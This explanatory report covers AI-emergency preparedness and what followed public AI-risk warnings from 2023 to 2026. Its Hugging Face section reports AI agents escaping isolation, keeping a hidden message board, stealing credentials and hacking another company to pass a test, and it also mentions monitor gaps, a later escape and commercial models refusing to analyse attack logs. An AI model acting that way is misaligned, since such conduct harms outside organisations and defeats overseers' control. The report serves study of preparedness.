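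After a loss of control, engineers would have to remove the threat before reconnecting anything, or they could lose control again. Gruetzemacher suggests running restarted data centres in a restricted "safe mode" until checks are complete. Recovery could be slow. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in less than an hour and a half, but many companies needed days to recover because staff had to repair computers by hand.

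### Does resilience help against an intelligent opponent?

Stored food wouldn't stop an AI system that was trying to kill everyone. Researchers disagree about whether resilience is therefore useless against such a system or could still decide the outcome.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND considered whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They couldn't rule it out, but they thought it would be immensely difficult because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. An AI system would need to have extinction as a goal, control important physical systems, persuade or deceive people, and keep itself running without human maintenance. They concluded that work on extinction risk is most useful when it also reduces the risk from smaller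 catastrophes and makes society more resilient.

Gruetzemacher argues that engineers can build protections, such as a manual switch at a power station, that rely on physical limits a very intelligent system can't argue or calculate its way around. He also argues that better food and medical supplies would make leaders more willing to order a disruptive shutdown in time, and that an AI system may be less likely to seek power if it expects people to be able to contain it. This last argument is the weakest because it depends on how an unknown system would weigh its chances. As he points out, a system that expected people to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

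In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that the odds are much worse. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. They think that if companies build superintelligence soon, the default result is loss of control, probably ending in extinction. They also doubt that defensive technology can keep up, since biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

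They propose an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. They want governments to build this capacity and eventually use it to halt work on the most advanced systems. They admit this would be difficult and isn't a complete strategy. The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares likewise argue that the only safe course is not to build superintelligence.

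Much of the disagreement comes down to how often people would face a system they could still contain. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious loss of control. In the cases where containment is possible, unprepared people fail 10% of the time and prepared people fail 5% of the time. In the other cases, everyone fails. The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the share of cases that nobody could contain:

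| Share of cases nobody could contain | Chance of catastrophe, unprepared | Chance of catastrophe, prepared | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09% | 0.60% | 45% |
| 20% | 2.80% | 2.40% | 14% |
| 90% | 9.10% | 9.05% | Under 1% |

Barnett and Scher would probably choose something like the last row, where preparing a response is nearly worthless compared with not building the system. Nobody can measure this share, and it may rise as AI systems become more capable. Resilience is therefore a good reason to expect to survive weaker or accidental failures, but it does little to justify building a system that nobody could stop.

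The two programmes also overlap. Governments would need to know where the large data centres are and have the authority to shut them down, both to enforce a halt and to carry out Gruetzemacher's Class 1 response. Barnett and Scher want researchers to study emergency response plans, among other subjects. The main conflict is over whether to keep building more capable systems while this work goes on.

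### The American practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published their first detailed guidance on AI agents that act against their operators' intentions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices. NIST is the federal standards institute, and the NSA is the intelligence agency that protects secret government networks. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the agencies wrote "super intelligence" because officials were under an executive order to use it instead of "artificial intelligence". The term therefore doesn't mean a system is smarter than people.

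The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. They also define a near miss, which lets companies learn from failures that did no harm. The practices cover five stages:

| Stage | Examples of what companies should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents only the access they need, score incidents by severity, run drills |
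| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity, and protect the monitoring and logs from the agents |
| Respond | Stop the affected agents, pause similar ones, preserve the evidence |
| Recover | Rebuild from copies known to be safe, and test whether the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | Tell affected organisations, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

Companies should also have people verify the important facts and have AI models from a different family cross-check them, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Before restarting, companies should record which risks they are accepting. The article, by a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, predicts that these practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If so, they could influence contracts and lawsuits even though companies don't have to follow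 them.

This plan is useful for an AI company, but it doesn't cover most of society. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents. In the TechRadar article, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that none of the outside organisations affected in 2026 was training or testing such agents when the agents reached it. The executive recommends that businesses keep their own logs of what agents do on their systems, so that they don't have to rely on the AI company. Mitiga stands to gain from this advice, but a hospital without such logs can't learn much about a breach on its own.

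### Plans for cyberattacks, and a line to Beijing

If an AI system attacked power or communications, American officials would probably begin with their plans for cyberattacks. A 2016 presidential directive set out the basic scheme. Officials rate an incident from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for imminent threats to large-scale infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. The FBI leads the investigation, CISA helps the owners of affected systems, and the intelligence agencies share what they know.

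Most of this would be useful whether the attacker was a person or a machine, apart from the search for a culprit the government can punish or deter.

An AI incident could also look like a foreign attack. Axios reported that in September 2026 the United States announced regular talks with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The two countries planned their next exchange by the end of November. An American official could use such a channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack coming from American computers. The channel only works if the other side answers and believes the explanation. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

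### The December warning about encryption

On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director warned that AI had produced discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Encryption protects bank payments, software updates and private messages. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat but asked government and industry to upgrade faster. They didn't name the affected encryption or give a timetable, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

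This call would have been very general on its own, but the NSA also advised owners of national security systems to move faster to encryption that future quantum computers shouldn't be able to break. Eight large technology companies supported the change and pointed to specific NIST standards. Banks and hospitals therefore had a definite action to take, even without knowing exactly what the AI systems had found.

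A day before the companies' statement, however, Anthropic published theoretical results on the mathematics behind two of those standards. Anthropic said in its announcement, reported in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), that the results have no practical effect on today's security. It still considers the two standards among the strongest available but has less long-term confidence in the kind of mathematics they use.

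One of Gruetzemacher's proposals is that robots should stop working unless they regularly receive encrypted permission from equipment that people control. This protection would be only as reliable as the encryption, and much of modern encryption depends on problems that mathematicians believe, but haven't proved, are hard to solve. A switch that physically disconnects the power doesn't depend on encryption.

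### Britain's position

Britain has issued AI guidance with other countries but has not passed a law for the most advanced AI systems. In May 2026 its cyber security agency and those of the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published advice on AI agents. They recommended starting with low-risk tasks and keeping people in charge, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*. The government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

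A 2026 study by Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, examines gaps in how the British government handles the risk of losing control of AI. Ministers have general emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The Act covers serious disruption to communications, money, food, water or energy, so it could apply to an AI emergency even though it doesn't mention AI. It would be better suited to managing the consequences than to deciding quickly which system to stop.

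### The danger of open-ended powers

A government that can switch off networks to stop an AI system can also use that power against its critics. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many of them during protests or conflicts. A shutdown would also stop people from calling an ambulance, checking official claims or organising help for their neighbours.

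Vague definitions make abuse easier. A Senate bill quoted by Stix and colleagues defines loss of control broadly enough to include a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which chatbots do every day. The definition is fairly harmless in a bill that would use it to study risks, but it would be dangerous in a law that let officials close networks or seize computers.

Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. In 2025 the United States was still renewing a national emergency that President Carter had declared over Iran in 1979. Gruetzemacher's escalation plan makes this problem worse, because officials would keep restrictions until they were confident the threat was gone. It is hard to prove that no hostile AI system remains anywhere, so a government that wanted to keep the powers could always say it wasn't sure.

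Supporters of broad powers can reasonably argue that a law with a narrow list of triggers might exclude the emergency that actually happens. Time limits and outside review would address much of this concern. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, Parliament has to approve emergency regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. An AI law could let officials isolate one data centre immediately on limited evidence, but require much stronger evidence and a quick vote to keep a national network closed. It should also protect emergency calls where possible and require the government to publish its evidence afterwards.

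### What a household can prepare for

A household can't detect or contain an AI system that has escaped human control, but it can prepare for some of the disruption. The supplies in Britain's Be Ready checklist would help if a cyberattack cut off banking, the internet or utilities for a few days, and cash would be especially useful if card payments failed. People who rely on medicine can ask their doctor or pharmacist about keeping a safe reserve.

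Some other steps cost very little:

- Write important phone numbers on paper, and agree where the family will meet if phones stop working.
- Keep a copy of essential documents and photographs on a drive that isn't connected to the internet.
- Install security updates, and replace a router that no longer receives them. Most people will get stronger encryption this way without having to choose it.
- Agree on a secret word for urgent calls, as the FBI advised in 2024, because criminals can use AI to imitate a relative's voice.

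These steps are worthwhile even if an AI emergency never happens, since power cuts, broken phones and scams are common. They offer little protection against months without power or deliveries, and none against a system able to kill everyone. People who work at a water company or a hospital can do more at work than at home, for example by checking that they could still run the pumps or find patients' records without a network connection.

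## What followed the public warnings about AI, 2023 to 2026

Researchers and officials made most of their plans for an AI emergency after 2023, when warnings of an AI catastrophe first got worldwide attention. By December 2026, people had tried a general call to prepare, several precise requests and some conditional commitments. AI agents had also carried out an attack that nobody had ordered. To compare these cases, it helps to ask what people requested and of whom, what others did within a year, and whether they would have done it anyway.

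### Twenty-two words

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence call to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of people had signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is short, according to its introduction, because the organisers thought people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. They expected a succinct statement to open up discussion and show how many experts shared those concerns. The brevity also left signatories less to disagree about, according to a report from The Verge that TechYes reposted.

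The warning told readers of a danger but gave them nothing to do about it, and messages of that kind did worst in experiments on fear appeals. Hypertext, a technology site, pointed out that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had signed without saying they would stop developing their models. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that the warning was a marketing ploy. The suspicion makes some sense, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. But Hinton had announced earlier that month that he was leaving Google, and many of the other signatories were academics with nothing to sell.

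In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for guardrails and new institutions. Leaving these out of the sentence itself probably made it easier for company heads to sign. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) noted that few people at the leading AI companies had signed a letter two months earlier that asked them to stop work.

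### Summits, institutes and a repealed order

Eight days after the release of the one-sentence statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament in September, and Sunak quoted it in a speech in October, a week before the summit.

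At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test advanced models. Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the US government.

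Much of this was already under way. Britain had set aside £100 million in April for the taskforce that became its institute. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies in early May, and Sunak discussed "existential threats" with three of them six days before the statement appeared. Tens of millions of people were using ChatGPT by then, so governments would probably have done something about AI in 2023 without the statement. The statement's best-supported effect is on what leaders talked about. Without it, a summit on AI might have dealt mainly with jobs, bias or copyright.

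Some of the results didn't last. President Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names that year, but they kept their staff and went on testing models. In July 2026, OpenAI cited the British institute's finding that one of its models could keep up long, complex cyber operations.

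In June 2026, the Trump administration partly returned to the idea of checking models. According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the president ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government could examine advanced models before their release, apparently because of cyber risks.

### A request for six months

The earlier letter was much more precise. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it asked governments to impose one if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter.

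No laboratory paused. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop companies from developing more powerful models, because they were in a "race to the bottom". Any company that stopped alone would have lost ground to the others. Elon Musk, one of the most famous signatories, announced his own AI company in July, before the proposed six-month pause would have ended.

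Because the request was precise, people could tell that it had failed. Google announced in May that it was training its next model, Gemini. An outsider who looked only at releases might have thought that the laboratories had complied, because no company released a model clearly more capable than GPT-4 during those six months. A pause in training is hard to verify unless someone can inspect the computers.

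The organisers later claimed a different kind of success. In MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023), Tegmark said the letter had made people feel able to voice a wider range of views about AI. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) similarly concluded that the letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, gave the letter some credit for governments' attention to AI policy, but he had signed it himself.

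These claims are plausible but almost impossible to check. The letter and the extinction statement appeared ten weeks apart, so anyone who credits one with the Bletchley summit could as easily credit the other. The Future of Life Institute admitted in its newsletter that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified. A year after the letter, Anthony Aguirre still described that race as out of control and unregulated in *The Pause Letter* (2024).

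### Promises with thresholds

Much of the argument over a pause is about whether AI is dangerous yet. A conditional commitment avoids this dispute, because people who disagree about today's models can still agree on what a company should do if a future model can, for example, break into well-protected computers by itself. Anthropic made commitments of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December.

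OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It is about "severe harm", by which OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. In each area, OpenAI describes abilities that could lead to such harm, tests its models for them, and takes on duties if a model has them. For cybersecurity, the two levels work as follows:

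| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws | Secure the model during development, and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

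This is much more useful than a general call because it gives engineers something to test and managers something to do. But OpenAI also judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. An internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

OpenAI can also rewrite the rules. It once promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In the 2025 version, it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI could even release a model with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

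Anthropic's policy has had one clear success and one retreat. In May 2025, the company applied stricter protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. It did not need evidence that an attack was coming. But in February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

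The argument for this change is that if a careful company stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one may end up with the most advanced AI. Tegmark gave the same reason for the failure of his letter. But the promise to pause no longer applies when companies are close together, which is when they have the strongest reasons to cut corners. The new version does commit Anthropic to publishing reports on the risks, which outsiders can examine even if they can't expect a pause.

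Unclear wording can weaken a commitment too. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as High in cybersecurity. Safety experts claimed that the company had skipped safeguards its own framework required against a model acting on its own goals. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). The framework's list of duties doesn't include this condition, but the accompanying explanation of the risk mentions long-range autonomy, so the text partly supports both sides. Five months later, OpenAI's agents worked independently for days during an attack on another company.

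### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. They got around both restrictions through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that had its own internet connection.

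OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's own account give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Began leaving messages for each other in Artifactory, then reached the internet through it | An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt Artifactory and resumed the tests |
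| 8–10 July | Regained internet access, rebuilt their message board and shared 14 Hugging Face credentials they had found online | No known response |
| 11–13 July | Ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and spread through several clusters | Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and shut the agents out |
| 13–19 July | Took control of a research cluster inside OpenAI | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and an alert reached OpenAI's security team on 19 July |
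| 20–21 July | OpenAI was already stopping the test runs | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and disclosed its role |

The agents broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions that would help them pass the test. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Many of the agents already had the answer they needed but believed the test would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

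The damage was small compared with that of a catastrophe. The agents obtained some private data, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is good evidence that preparing can help even when the threat is unknown. The company still didn't know whose agents had attacked it, or which model they used, but it had an AI system that picked out suspicious patterns in its security logs. Its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. They then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

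During the response, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the models refused because the logs were full of attack code. Its staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers, and advised other organisations to have one tested and ready before an incident.

The people at OpenAI who handled the July outage hadn't grasped the significance of what a colleague's team had seen in May, so they treated the outage as a fault in one piece of software. OpenAI also had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it hadn't switched them on for these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though this was easier to estimate once the company knew what to look for.

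OpenAI learned of its responsibility only partly from its own alarm. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes how the company asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

### Two pauses in training

After the attack, OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its advanced models could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. It also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false, they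 are expected to pause the activity.

The attack was only one reason for the pause. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the attack. Under the framework, the company had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. It stopped much of the work on Astra, continued the parts that met its new security rules, and held back its largest training run until 28 August.

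On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

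In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI has other filters that may catch the requests Astra didn't refuse. The threshold led to a delay and real restrictions, but OpenAI defined it, ran the tests and approved the release, so the commitment depends on OpenAI's willingness to enforce it against itself.

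On 20 September, soon after the new precautions took effect, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The escape shows that the isolation still had gaps, but OpenAI responded far more quickly than in the summer, when about eight weeks passed between the first sighting of unauthorised internet access and a full response.

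OpenAI has since made its research models easier to stop. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes a policy OpenAI published on 18 November. The policy includes a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each project to build its own off switch. OpenAI also requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for the next step.

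Outsiders have checked only parts of this. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published a 91-page report on the July attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, so their task did not include the missed warnings in May.

In October, the two organisations published the results of a wider pilot review. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

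The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the attack. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

### Requests to slow down, and the White House accord

AI companies began to ask for a slower pace in 2026. On 4 June, Anthropic revived the idea of a pause because AI systems might soon improve themselves and become harder to control. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) replied that three years had passed since the original letter, humans were still around, and American unemployment was only 4.3%. This is a fair answer to anyone who predicted disaster by 2026, but a much weaker one to a warning about systems that don't exist yet. The attack on Hugging Face came five weeks later.

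Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more specific in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The other two require rivals to act together. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* also asked for specific steps.

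On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review the results. The aims include stopping models from entering computer systems in unintended ways, as happened in July.

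The accord has no means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells this kind of assessment, but the question is a good one, because a company can choose an undemanding auditor if nobody sets standards for auditors. The government's new AI task force might let the industry set up its own body to write such standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

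The accord became more precise after it was signed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines that officials and companies agreed on 3 December:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team, hired the auditor and announced a process for its internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for those controls in place, and aimed to hold the board committee's first meeting |

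Now that the accord has dates, anyone can check in January whether a company has named its auditor. It will take longer to find out whether the auditor gets to see anything important. An auditor who visits once a year would learn much less than the resident evaluators Amodei proposed.

### Alarm, requests and accidents compared

The fastest and most expensive actions came after accidents. OpenAI stopped training twice within about two months, something that 30,000 signatures had failed to achieve in 2023. The table compares the main cases:

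| Case | Request | What followed | Likely without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All laboratories should stop training stronger systems for six months | No pause, more public debate | The debate, probably |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | No particular action | A summit, two institutes and a US order | Much of it, perhaps with less attention to extinction |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold, August 2026 | OpenAI should halt development until it had specified safeguards | Delays and limits on Astra | Partly, because the attack had already led to tighter security |
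| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | None | A two-week pause, new monitoring, outside reports | Probably not so soon |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Outside evaluators and a coordinated pace | A matching promise from OpenAI | The evaluators, perhaps, after the attack |

The pause letter and Amodei's request for evaluators were both precise, but the letter failed and the request quickly led to a promise. The obvious difference is that letting in a few evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up six months of progress. Anthropic could also begin without its competitors. A small request that one company can carry out alone seems much more likely to succeed, but it may also do less to prevent a catastrophe.

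The cause of the accord is less clear. Trump signed it 17 days after Amodei's essay and ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Both probably made the accord more likely, but the administration's voluntary scheme for examining models had already begun in June. Relying on dates can also be misleading. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating AI companies before OpenAI's disclosure, although the investigation became public in September and looked like a response to the attack.

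With so few cases, a striking pattern can easily be luck. A company paused training within a month of each of the two incidents at OpenAI. Of the three public calls to slow down (the 2023 letter, Anthropic's in June 2026 and Amodei's in September), only Amodei's was followed by a pause within a month, eight days after his essay appeared. Suppose calls and incidents were equally likely to precede a pause. If Amodei's essay is not counted as preceding one, the chance that the two events followed by a pause would both be incidents is one in ten. If it is counted, the chance that both incidents would be among the three events followed by a pause is three in ten.

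OpenAI blamed the September pause on the escape, so the essay probably deserves little credit for it. Still, reclassifying that one case tripled the odds that the pattern is due to chance. The two incidents also happened at one company within ten weeks, so they are not really separate pieces of evidence. The AI of 2023 couldn't have broken into Hugging Face by itself, so the same letter asking for a six-month pause might have done better in August 2026 than it did in March 2023.

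The earlier warnings may also have affected the response to the accidents. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first thresholds within nine months of the pause letter, and the two government institutes date from the same year. When Astra's test results came in, OpenAI already had a definition of "Critical" and a rule attached to it. If nobody had worried about such a model in 2023, its staff would have had to invent both during the emergency.
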